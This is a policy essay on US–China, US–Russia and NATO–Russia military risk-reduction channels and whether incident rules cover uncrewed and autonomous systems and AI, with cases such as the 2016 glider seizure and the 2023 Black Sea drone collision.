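The United States and China have two arrangements meant to keep their ships and aircraft from getting too close. The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement set up meetings where officers discuss encounters, and a 2014 memorandum lists rules for conduct during them. Most of those rules depend on someone aboard who can see the other craft, judge the situation and answer messages.

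### How the maritime talks work

Defense Secretary William Cohen and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed the 1998 agreement in Beijing. Its text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, provides for three kinds of meeting. The two countries take turns hosting an annual meeting, which lasts two or three days. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which includes defence and foreign ministry officials and officers who serve at sea. Working groups of specialists study particular subjects and report to the annual meeting. The two sides can also agree to a special meeting about a specific concern. Both must accept every agenda item, so either one can keep drones off the agenda.

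The people who attend these talks work closer to the ships and aircraft than those at the policy talks. In Qingdao in 2024, Major General Jay Bargeron of the Indo-Pacific Command met Rear Admiral Wang Qiang of the Chinese navy's headquarters, according to Sim in *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks*. Officers from the US Pacific Fleet and both countries' air forces also took part. By May 2026 the American team included the Coast Guard, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026).

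If an American pilot complains that a Chinese fighter came too close, the pilot's own command decides whether the pass was unsafe, and the US government may protest at once through its embassy. Each delegation can give its account at the next maritime meeting, but nobody rules on who was right. The National Interest's *MOUs* pointed out that neither the memorandum nor the talks provide for enforcement, and asked whether a side that punished a pilot would tell the other. The heads of delegation sign a summary of the annual meeting, which they may release, but the details stay confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether an officer has ever admitted a mistake, though the confidentiality makes it easier to admit one.

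### The Shanghai session of November 2026

The talks, suspended in 2022, resumed in April 2024, and the two militaries have met regularly since. They held a working group in Hawaii in May 2026, six months before the annual session in Shanghai. After the Hawaii meeting, the Chinese navy agreed that better communication could reduce miscalculation. It also objected to actions that harm China's security "under the pretext of freedom of navigation and overflight", according to Reuters' *Chinese and US militaries met in Hawaii, stressed communication, Chinese navy says* (2026). Chinese accounts of the Shanghai session, which overlapped with the Shenzhen summit, do not include this objection.

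Xinhua reported that the two sides had agreed on the 2027 agenda, while China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) said only that they had exchanged ideas about topics. Neither report mentions uncrewed systems. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), said the rules need to be refined regularly but did not specify which ones.

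### What the 2014 rules require

The two defence departments signed the memorandum in November 2014 and added an annex on encounters between aircraft in September 2015. The memorandum is not legally binding and mostly repeats existing rules, including the international collision regulations and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary code that 21 countries agreed to in 2014. Under a draft of CUES, crews were to fire green, yellow or red flares in different situations and were given a list of English phrases, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*.

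The rules set no minimum distance. Glaser (2015) explained in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* that safe separation between aircraft depends on the circumstances, which leaves split-second decisions to fighter pilots. The annex also has generous exceptions. Pilots should follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" (quoted in The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences*, 2015). Glaser expected that an American bomber asserting its right to fly through China's air defence zone would probably not answer a Chinese interceptor.

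### Do the rules apply without a crew?

The preamble of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) refers to "naval vessels and military aircraft" without specifying whether they must have crews. The preamble also cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, so on a strict reading a drone boat is not a warship.

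American lawyers read the law more broadly. Kraska (2022), in the Korean-language paper *2022년 해군 작전법에 관한 지휘관 지침서와 무인자율주행함*, reports that the US Navy's legal handbook gives uncrewed ships the same kind of navigation rights as other vessels. The collision regulations may also cover uncrewed ships, because they define a vessel by its use for transport on water and do not mention a crew. But the regulations require a lookout "by sight and hearing", and it is debatable whether a camera and a microphone are enough. Under the law of the sea, ships are also expected to help people in distress, and Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* raises the question of how a vessel with nobody aboard could do that.

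Even if both governments accepted that the 2014 rules cover uncrewed vehicles, some clauses would work much better than others.

| Rule | With a crew | With nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| State identity and intentions by radio, in English | The pilot or captain answers | A remote operator can answer through a relay; a vehicle that has lost its link may stay silent |
| Use flares and standard phrases | Sailors recognise and return the signal | Works only if designers have fitted the equipment and taught the software the signals |
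| Keep a safe distance | The crew judges it | Engineers must choose a number, which the rules do not supply |
| An intercepted aircraft avoids reckless manoeuvres | The pilot sees the fighter and flies steadily | The drone may make a programmed turn without detecting the fighter |
| Do not close too fast, misuse lasers or disrupt flights from a ship | The crew holds back | Engineers can program most of these limits in advance |
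| Avoid rude language and gestures | The pilot holds back | Only a remote operator's words matter |
| Follow the rules if the mission permits | The commander weighs the mission against safety | Someone must make that choice before launch or by remote control |

Radio silence causes the most trouble. If a crewed ship does not answer, its rival can look for people on deck or watch how the ship reacts to a signal, but a silent drone boat offers fewer clues. Silence does not necessarily break the rules, either. Kraska and Pedrozo note in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* that the annex encourages aircrews to communicate but does not require them to.

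The collision regulations offer a partial remedy. A ship that is unable to manoeuvre normally shows two red lights, one above the other, and a drone boat could switch on the same lights when its control system fails. But a frigate's captain could not tell from the lights whether the boat was armed, and a faulty program might not detect its own failure.

### China's seizure of an underwater drone in 2016

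On 15 December 2016 the USNS *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. Sailors from a Chinese navy ship launched a small boat and took one of the gliders. The *Bowditch*'s crew asked for it back by radio. The Chinese crew acknowledged the call but sailed away with the glider.

The US government then protested through diplomats. On 17 December the Pentagon announced that it had reached an understanding through direct contact with Chinese authorities. The Chinese navy returned the glider on 20 December, five days after taking it. Neither government said that the maritime safety talks had played a part.

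China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships, while the Pentagon called the glider a clearly marked American vessel with sovereign immunity. CUES did not settle the dispute because, as Huang reported in *China and US 'need rules' for underwater drone clashes*, it does not cover underwater drones. Yan Yan, a maritime lawyer at a Chinese government think tank, told Huang that an appendix could add them. More than seven years later, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) still urged the United States and China to amend their own agreements to cover uncrewed systems.

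### The Black Sea collision of 2023

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. They flew close to it and dumped fuel on it for about half an hour, and then one of them struck its propeller. The drone's operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre.

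The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador that day. On 15 March Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and General Mark Milley spoke to his counterpart, Valery Gerasimov. These calls came within about a day of the incident but did not settle the dispute. Austin said American aircraft would keep flying where international law allowed, and the Russian side blamed American spying near Crimea. On 16 March the Pentagon released the drone's video, which showed a fighter dumping fuel and the damaged propeller. In July a Russian fighter damaged another MQ-9 over Syria.

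The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement still applied to the United States and Russia, but its definition of aircraft covers only "manned" craft. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* concludes that the Russian pilots' actions would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Extending the definition to uncrewed aircraft might have given the Americans a stronger complaint, but it probably would not have saved the drone. CNAS likewise points out that no voluntary rule can stop a government that wants to break it.

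Nobody was hurt in either case, and the United States did not retaliate with force. Donald Trump called off strikes on Iran in 2019 partly because he thought the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. These cases suggest that governments find it easier not to retaliate when the craft involved has no crew. Rivals may also be more tempted to start an incident with an uncrewed craft, because they can do things to it that they could hardly do to a crewed one. Chinese sailors, for example, picked one up and called it an unidentified device.

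### Why the fall in risky intercepts is hard to credit to talks

In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in about two years, more than in the previous decade. With intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300. The Pentagon's December 2024 annual report described a fall since late 2023 but gave no total to compare with the 180. The published accounts of the May and November 2026 maritime meetings contain no counts either, so the size of the reported fall is unclear.

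It is hard to credit the maritime talks with starting the fall in dangerous intercepts, because American officials were already reporting fewer of them by the time the maritime officers met in April 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. Xi may have decided then that he wanted calmer relations, and so both agreed to the talks and told his forces to hold back.

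The earlier increase supports the same conclusion. The 180 intercepts began in the autumn of 2021, when the 2014 rules were in force and the maritime talks were still taking place. The officers held a session that December, according to VOVWORLD's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*. Glaser counted at least five dangerous intercepts in 2014 and reported that they became less frequent over the next year, as the two sides completed their rules. Either the rules helped for a while or Chinese leaders had other reasons for restraint in 2015.

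The count of risky intercepts also depends on how often American aircraft fly near China and on what the Pentagon considers risky. Measuring risky intercepts per hundred reconnaissance flights would separate a change in Chinese behaviour from a change in American activity. The talks may still have helped keep the number down by letting officers raise individual cases, but showing this would require the confidential records.

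### The proposed agreement on autonomous incidents

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They worried that these systems could cause incidents even without malfunctioning. A human captain can interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous system follows its programming even when the programmed response has become foolish in a situation its commander may not have foreseen.

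The agreement would follow the 1972 model but cover the behavior of uncrewed vehicles. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in March 2026, Horowitz describes it as a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. He suggests building on the US–China maritime talks. Officers could, for example, explain what an uncrewed patrol boat will do if it loses contact with its operators or if a ship blocks its path, without sharing its code.

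CNAS offered more specific measures in 2024:

- standard signals for uncrewed vehicles, including one for loss of control
- areas that armed uncrewed vehicles would stay out of
- a promise not to put nuclear weapons on them.

These measures would apply to both remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. That is sensible because, as Kahl points out, a rival can hardly tell the two apart.

Some objections to the existing rules would apply to a new agreement too. Kraska and Pedrozo argue that the 2015 annex weakened international law by restating binding duties as things pilots "should" do. A head of the US Navy, quoted in Pedrozo's 2012 article, argued against a separate incidents agreement with China on the grounds that the collision regulations were already adequate. Both arguments are stronger for crewed ships than for drones, because existing law sets no signal for a vehicle to show that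 its operators have lost control of it.

War on the Rocks reports that such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, judging from scenario exercises, and that uncrewed systems could help stability at that stage. A commander might prefer to send a drone into a disputed area because losing it would not kill anyone, and an agreed exclusion zone would remove that option. CNAS also warns that a broken agreement can give the wronged side a reason to escalate.

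Governments have shown some interest in the proposal but have not publicly adopted it. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible, and officials and military officers joined AI company staff and scholars at a workshop on the subject. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant thought people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than in all the years before. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon's office for emerging military technology. While he was there, the United States promoted its broader Political Declaration on military AI, which sixty countries have endorsed, but did not publicly propose an incidents agreement to China. The 1998 agreement already allows a working group to study the idea in 2027 if both sides put it on the agenda.

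## Russia's talks with the United States and NATO

The United States and Russia still have the incidents at sea agreement, the missile launch notices and the risk reduction centres that they negotiated during the Cold War, but they have discussed AI far less than the United States and China have. American and Russian officials touched on it in July 2021 in the Strategic Stability Dialogue, their official talks on nuclear weapons and related technologies, which broke off seven months later when Russia invaded Ukraine. NATO's council with Russia last met in January 2022 and discussed other matters.

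### The dialogue from 2017 to 2020

The two foreign ministries ran the dialogue, and defence officials and military officers joined the delegations. The United States had stopped earlier talks of this kind in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. According to Deep Cuts' *Russian-U.S. Strategic Stability Talks* (2020), the governments agreed in the summer of 2017 to resume talks, and their delegations met in Helsinki on 12 September.

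In March 2018 Russia cancelled a round of talks because the Americans, citing alleged Russian cyberattacks, had decided not to hold consultations on cybersecurity. When the delegations met, they often argued about violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, until it collapsed in August 2019. The American delegation had four leaders in three years, while Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov led the Russian side throughout.

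The American summary of a round of talks in January 2020, quoted in AP's *US-Russia hold new strategic talks on arms control* (2020), lists nuclear stockpiles, strategy, crisis stability and the future of arms control. In Vienna that June, the two sides agreed to form three working groups, which an unnamed American official said would cover nuclear warheads and doctrine, verification, and space. *No Progress Toward Extending New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Russian officials told the newspaper Kommersant they had not necessarily agreed to discuss warheads. Neither side's account of the working groups mentions AI.

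Technical experts met in July 2020, and senior officials met again in August and October. The Trump administration offered to extend New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, if Russia froze its total number of warheads and allowed intrusive checks at the sites where it made them. Moscow eventually accepted a one-year freeze but refused the checks. Deep Cuts describes the whole process as mainly an exchange of views.

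After taking office in January 2021, Joe Biden agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend New START for five years, to February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit*, 2021).

### Geneva in 2021, and the one known mention of AI

Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021 and announced a new round of the dialogue. According to the White House's *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021), it aims to lay "the groundwork for future arms control and risk reduction measures". The statement repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and does not name any new technology.

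The delegations met at the US mission in Geneva on 28 July. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman led the American side, which included officials from the National Security Council and the defence and energy departments. Afterwards a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that the two sides had touched on space, cyberspace policy and the strategic implications of AI as well as arms control. In *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks*, Reif and Bugos (2021) report this remark and interpret it as a hint about subjects for future working groups.

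This is good evidence that someone raised AI, but it does not show who raised it, how long it was discussed, or whether the other side replied. The official summaries don't answer these questions either. The State Department spokesman, Ned Price, listed threats to strategic stability, arms control and the format of later sessions. The Russian foreign ministry mentioned approaches to stability, arms control and measures to reduce risks.

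*U.S., Russia hold nuclear talks in Geneva after summit push*, another news report of the same meeting, quotes a senior State Department official on "new emerging technologies that can upset strategic stability". The reporter then explains that such threats could include AI-controlled weapons, cyberattacks on nuclear systems and hypersonic weapons, but does not attribute this list to the official. The report therefore does not show that the delegations discussed AI-controlled weapons.

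Andrey Baklitskiy, a Russian arms control scholar, told reporters in Geneva that the officials were starting "pretty much from scratch". Given that, a passing reference to AI was probably the most anyone could expect from a single day of talks.

### The two working groups

The delegations met again in Geneva on 30 September. Ryabkov said in TASS's *Russia, US agree to set up two working groups on strategic stability* that the two sides had exchanged written questions beforehand and spent part of the session answering them. The delegations then set up a Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control and a Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects.

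The arms control group was to consider what could follow New START. Ryabkov said it would deal with "concepts and theories", and the group on capabilities and actions with "practical aspects and what the sides have". In *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, Bugos (2021) suggested that the capabilities group might discuss long-range precision weapons, including hypersonic ones, and tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons, which New START did not limit.

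The phrase "capabilities and actions" was convenient because each government could put its own complaints under it. Tomero (2021), a former Pentagon official, notes in *US-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue* that Ryabkov wanted the phrase to include a promise that NATO would not expand eastwards. She writes that the dialogue regularly covered the risks of space and cyber technologies, but she doesn't mention AI. She cites Russian press reports that named four officials as heads of the groups, all from the State Department or the Russian foreign ministry.

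The table shows what each government wanted to discuss and what officials said about it in public.

| Subject | Who pressed for it | Public statements in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Russia | A US official said the Russians raised it in July; the Americans answered that their defences were meant for Iran and North Korea |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | United States | Bonnie Jenkins, the senior arms control official, listed them among American aims in September |
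| New kinds of long-range nuclear delivery systems | United States | Jenkins listed these too |
| Long-range conventional weapons | Russia | Ryabkov wanted them in a new "security equation" |
| Space | Both, with different complaints | A US official said the two sides touched on it in July |
| Cyberattacks | Both, with different complaints | Touched on in July; experts also met separately |
| NATO's expansion | Russia | Ryabkov called it an action with strategic effects in December |
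| AI | Unknown | A US official said the two sides touched on its strategic implications in July |

No published agenda assigned AI to either group, so we can only infer where it would have been discussed. Some uses would have fitted the group on capabilities and actions. Russia was developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that must find its own way across an ocean. American negotiators could have raised its autonomy under the heading of new delivery systems by asking how it navigates and whether its operators can recall it. A cyberattack that used AI against command networks would have counted as an action.

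Software that analyses warning data would have been harder to fit under the group's title, because it is not a weapon and installing it does nothing to a rival. The title encouraged each side to ask about the other's threatening behaviour but gave neither a natural opening to discuss faults in its own systems.

### Cyber talks and private experts

The most relevant discussion may have taken place in separate cybersecurity talks run by the two countries' security councils. In *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability*, Romashkina (2022), a specialist at the Moscow research institute IMEMO, counts five main and intermediate consultations. She writes that the Americans mostly wanted Russia to stop criminal gangs from attacking companies with ransomware. Russian officials also wanted to discuss cyberattacks on military command and control systems.

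Romashkina hoped both states would make a political commitment not to carry out cyberattacks on each other's strategic control systems. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang later proposed a similar rule for AI and nuclear command networks. Romashkina's account favours her own government, and she accuses the Americans of ignoring Russian concerns. But it suggests that Russian negotiators were willing in 2021 to discuss threats to command systems, where AI errors could do great damage.

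Private experts discussed new technologies in more detail. Retired officers and specialists from both countries met in a dialogue that the EastWest Institute started in 2020 and the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, later took over. The dialogue's report, with an overview by Stepanova (2022), covers emerging technologies and military incidents, and includes a Russian paper by Vladimir Dvorkin on cruise missiles and autonomous nuclear weapon systems. CSIS's *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control* presents several expert proposals for dividing up official negotiations, one of which included a track on "new domains such as cyber defense and automation". These proposals do not show what the official working groups planned to discuss.

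### How the dialogue ended

The September meeting produced two working groups and a promise of further talks. Keaten and Lee reported no other tangible results in *US, Russia to push ahead on arms control, strategic talks*. The Americans were still reviewing their nuclear policy, and Ryabkov called their ideas "immature at this stage". They had hoped to hold another round by the end of the year, but it slipped to early 2022, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

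On 15 December, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Ryabkov gave an American diplomat two draft agreements, one for the United States and one for NATO. The drafts would have barred American medium-range missiles from areas where they could hit Russia and required the United States to withdraw its nuclear weapons from Europe. NATO officials rejected their draft. Jake Sullivan said Washington was prepared to negotiate on the basis of the other.

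Sherman and Ryabkov met in Geneva on 10 January 2022 for what the State Department called an extraordinary session of the dialogue. Sherman brought Lieutenant General James Mingus, the director of operations for the American Joint Staff, and Ryabkov brought Colonel General Alexander Fomin, a deputy defence minister. The Americans offered to discuss where each side put its missiles and how large its exercises should be. Ryabkov insisted on a guarantee that Ukraine would never join NATO, and Sherman refused. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the United States suspended the dialogue.

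The working groups had existed for less than five months. Neither published findings, and the two governments never agreed on a definition, notification or rule for any new technology.

### NATO's council with Russia and its shared air picture

NATO and Russia set up the NATO–Russia Council in 2002. Its members, including Russia, discuss security as individual states and decide by consensus. Before 2014, nuclear experts from both sides compiled a glossary in English and Russian, and observers attended exercises in which the nuclear powers practised responding to an accident with a warhead. Deep Cuts notes that the two sides discussed nuclear transparency extensively in this forum from the late 1990s until 2014.

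NATO and Russia also exchanged live data through the Cooperative Airspace Initiative, which began operating in December 2011 and was meant to stop terrorists from using a hijacked airliner as a weapon. Poland, Norway and Turkey took part for NATO. Their sites at Warsaw, Bodø and Ankara were paired with Russian sites at Kaliningrad, Murmansk and Rostov-on-Don, and coordination centres in Warsaw and Moscow connected them.

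An exchange generally began when air traffic staff on one side noticed that an aircraft near the border had left its route or stopped answering the radio. Their system sent the aircraft's track to the other side, so that both saw it in the same place. Staff from the two sides then spoke and decided whose fighters should intercept it. In a June 2011 exercise, Polish and Russian fighters practised this by following an aircraft posing as a hijacked plane.

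The project succeeded because it required the governments to share little secret information. Both feared the same third party, and they shared tracks of air traffic near their borders without having to reveal where their own bombers were. A similar system could report stray drones, since a drone's position matters more to a neighbour than the software that steers it.

NATO ended this project and all other practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014 because of Russia's annexation of Crimea. The consequences became clearer on the night of 9 September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland and offered to consult the Polish defence ministry, but many European officials thought the incursion was deliberate. Belarus, Russia's ally, had warned Polish officers that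 drones were heading their way, and Poland's top general acknowledged that the warning had helped. Had the project continued, Polish commanders would have had a Russian officer to ask about the drones while they were still in the air, though a shared air picture would not have shown whether Russia meant to send them.

### NATO–Russia meetings from 2014 to 2022

NATO kept the NATO-Russia Council open for political discussion after 2014, and it met ten times between April 2016 and July 2019. NATO's public summaries list Ukraine, Afghanistan, military activities, transparency and risk reduction, and later the dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They do not list AI or autonomous weapons, though the full discussions are confidential and a delegate may have mentioned AI in passing.

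The meetings dealt with more immediate dangers. In 2017, for example, Russia briefed the allies on its large exercise Zapad, and NATO described one of its own. Delegates also discussed air safety over the Baltic Sea, where Russian military aircraft often flew without the transponders that show an aircraft's position to air traffic controllers. An officer could have used that discussion to raise the subject of uncrewed aircraft.

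Generals from the two sides also spoke directly. General Petr Pavel, then chairman of NATO's Military Committee, telephoned Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, in March 2017. They met that September in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, which belonged to neither side's alliance. Curtis Scaparrotti and Tod Wolters, the American generals who successively commanded NATO's forces in Europe, also met Gerasimov there in 2018, 2019 and 2020. According to the published accounts, the generals discussed exercises and ways to avoid incidents. Because Gerasimov could give orders to forces, he was a better contact in an emergency than an ambassador in Brussels.

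On 6 September 2021, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said publicly that arms control should cover more technologies, including autonomous platforms and AI, the Arms Control Association reported. At the time, the NATO-Russia Council had not met for more than two years.

A month later NATO expelled eight members of Russia's mission in Brussels, calling them undeclared intelligence officers. Russia responded on 18 October by suspending the mission. It also closed NATO's military liaison mission in Moscow and told the alliance to contact the Russian ambassador in Belgium about urgent matters. Both sides lost staff who routinely passed on questions.

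The council next met in Brussels on 12 January 2022, for about four hours. Fomin and Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko represented Russia and wanted to discuss the draft agreement and Ukraine. The allies proposed a series of meetings on exercises, dangerous incidents, arms control, and space and cyber threats, and offered to reopen the two missions. Stoltenberg did not mention AI when he listed the proposed topics afterwards. The Russian delegates did not accept the proposed meetings, and the council had not met again by early December 2026.

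### Contact during the war

On 1 March 2022, five days after the invasion began, the Pentagon opened an emergency line between the US European Command in Stuttgart and Russia's defence ministry. It was meant to prevent clashes between American and Russian forces operating near each other. In November 2022, an American official said that the two sides tested the line regularly but that the Americans had used it only once for a real concern, about Russian military activity near important infrastructure in Ukraine.

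Ministers and top officers also spoke occasionally by telephone. In October 2022 Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, told Lloyd Austin that Ukraine might set off a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. The American, British and French governments publicly rejected the claim, fearing that Russia would use it as an excuse to escalate. Austin and Shoigu talked again in March 2023, after a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea. Gerasimov spoke to General Charles Q. Brown, the top American officer, in November 2024.

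Arms control talks fared worse. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He argued that the United States was helping Ukraine attack bases for Russia's nuclear bombers, so it was absurd for Washington to ask to inspect those bases. In June Sullivan offered unconditional talks on managing nuclear risks and on what should follow New START, and American officials later sent written proposals.

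Russian officials refused that year to separate arms control from the war. They said the United States first had to change its hostile policy towards Russia. American officials wanted to keep nuclear risks apart from other disputes because relations were so bad. The Cold War record better supports the American position, since naval officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But neither power was then helping a third party strike the other's nuclear bases, and Putin's objection to inspections had some merit even though his own invasion had created the problem. The objection was much weaker when applied to exchanging definitions or warning messages about AI, which would not have let inspectors near a bomber.

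In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly said the United States would welcome a Russian or Chinese statement matching the American, British and French commitment to keep humans rather than AI in control of nuclear weapons, OODA Loop reported. China agreed to narrower wording that November. Russia does not appear to have made the same commitment in any bilateral talks with the United States.

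### The agreement of February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but the two governments did not reach an agreement.

On the same day, the US European Command announced that the United States and Russia would restore high-level military dialogue. The agreement came out of talks on Ukraine in Abu Dhabi, where General Alexus Grynkewich had met senior Russian and Ukrainian officers. Grynkewich commands both US and NATO forces in Europe, but he made this agreement for the United States. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the command said contact between the militaries offers "increased transparency and de-escalation".

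The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026) dates the suspension of this dialogue to 2021, although Austin, Brown and their Russian counterparts had spoken several times since. The governments no longer held regular talks, in which officers could raise a subject before it became urgent, but Al-Monitor notes that they had kept an emergency line throughout.

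The restored dialogue has produced few public results. In June the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said both governments understood that they needed to resume dialogue, according to RT (2026), which suggests that at least some talks were still stalled. The next three-way meeting on Ukraine did not take place until 10 and 11 November, again in Abu Dhabi.

Grynkewich led the security working group there, according to Life.ru (2026), a Russian news site citing Axios. Beforehand, he said that officers had already made significant progress in three-way talks and that he expected more, the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026) reported. He did not say that the progress extended beyond Ukraine.

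Russia sent five main delegates and six experts. Meduza's *Who represented Russia at the Abu Dhabi peace talks?* (2026) reports that they included diplomats, military officials and officers of the FSB, the domestic security service, and that Moscow never officially announced the list. Reuters' *Russian negotiator reports some progress after Ukraine talks, sees no EU role* (2026) reports that Vladimir Medinsky, the presidential aide who led them, said the two sides had reached an understanding on some issues. He also said a future security framework for Europe had been a central theme.

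Raufoglu, in *Abu Dhabi Talks Advance Diplomacy, Not Peace*, saw a modest humanitarian result from the talks in Abu Dhabi and little progress towards ending the war. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Why do Abu Dhabi talks resume after nine-month pause?* that the Ukrainian analyst Iuliia Osmolovska called the talks an imitation of peace that produced only a prisoner swap. Her criticism concerns the war and leaves open whether the military contacts were useful for avoiding accidents. The publicly disclosed topics of the meeting did not include AI.

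Drones could still bring AI into the talks. If the two armies stopped fighting, officers would need to agree on which drone flights break a ceasefire and what to do about a drone that crosses the line after losing its signal. These would be rules for uncrewed systems, though the officers probably wouldn't call them AI rules. The framework for European security that Medinsky mentioned could also cover such rules, but NATO would have to take part, and it was not itself represented in Abu Dhabi.

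NATO's members have begun to make separate arrangements with Russia. In October Slovakia and Russia were preparing to exchange military attachés again, and the Slovak politician Tibor Gašpar said this would help reduce the risk of escalation, according to Lenta.ru (2026). One member's attaché can pass on a question but cannot speak for the other members. On 18 November Vesti (2026) reported that Grynkewich had told an Italian newspaper that he did not think a conflict between Russia and NATO was imminent, and that communication channels help prevent misunderstandings. The next day in Shenzhen, Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping promised a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks.

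### Which links kept working

| Link | Since February 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Still exchange notices of missile launches; no longer handle New START data |
| Emergency line between the US European Command and Moscow | Open since March 2022; rarely used for a real incident in its first months |
| Calls between defence ministers and top officers | Occasional, usually after an incident or during a scare |
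| Contact between the presidents | Rare under Biden; Trump and Putin have spoken directly several times |
| Regular high-level military dialogue | Agreed again in February 2026; no public programme |
| Strategic Stability Dialogue | Suspended |
| NATO–Russia Council | No meeting |

The risk reduction centres, set up in 1987, have survived better than the other channels, although they have much less to do. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START about the location and movement of missiles and bombers. Russia stopped sending these notices after it suspended its participation in the treaty, and the United States stopped sending most of its own that June.

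In March 2023, Ryabkov told reporters that Russia had stopped all notifications, but a day later he explained that it would still give notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. That agreement does not depend on New START, so it did not end when the treaty expired in 2026.

The centres also carried a message during the war. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new medium-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had sent the Americans an automatic notice 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that a warning had arrived shortly beforehand. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of this range, so it did not require Russia to give notice. Russian leaders evidently wanted to keep American officers from mistaking the launch for a nuclear attack, and half an hour was enough warning for that.

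The United States and Russia have already added a new technology to the centres' work without a new treaty or new equipment. In 2013 they agreed to use the centres for messages about cyber incidents that threatened national security. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this arrangement to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election. The United States was accusing Russia of deliberate action, so the example is little evidence of whether either government would admit to a fault of its own. To add AI, the two governments would mainly have to agree on a form and on which incidents to report, and the working groups of 2021 might have been a place to draft these terms.

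## Talks among the five nuclear-weapon states, and the three-way pledge of 2026

American and Russian diplomats also meet in the P5 process, which brings together the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. AI does not appear in the talks' published statements, and at larger UN meetings the five have opposed or avoided texts on AI in nuclear command. The P5 process still seems a natural place to discuss the subject, because it continued after the Strategic Stability Dialogue broke off in 2022 and includes China, which has long resisted formal nuclear negotiations with the United States and Russia. In November 2026 three of the five promised a separate dialogue on nuclear risks.

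### How the P5 process works

A British defence secretary proposed the talks in February 2008, and London hosted the first conference in September 2009. The tenth took place in Paris in December 2021. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reproduces the statements from these conferences and smaller meetings since.

The five states take turns as coordinator, usually for about a year each. The coordinator convenes the meetings and often briefs other governments afterwards. Deputy foreign ministers or officials of similar rank lead the full conferences. Experts meet separately on narrower subjects, such as verifying a nuclear test ban.

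The exchange on nuclear doctrines is the part most relevant to AI. Each delegation explains its government's policy on nuclear weapons, so that the others are less likely to misread it. In Paris the five called this exchange "a tangible risk reduction measure". But a British contribution to a series by the European Leadership Network, a think tank, describes the exchanges as largely static formal presentations that do little to test how one country might misinterpret another's forces.

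The five states have also written a glossary of nuclear terms. They set up a working group led by China in 2011, published the first edition in 2015 and endorsed a second in December 2021. If a joint definition of "human control" took as long as the first edition, work begun in 2026 would finish in about 2030.

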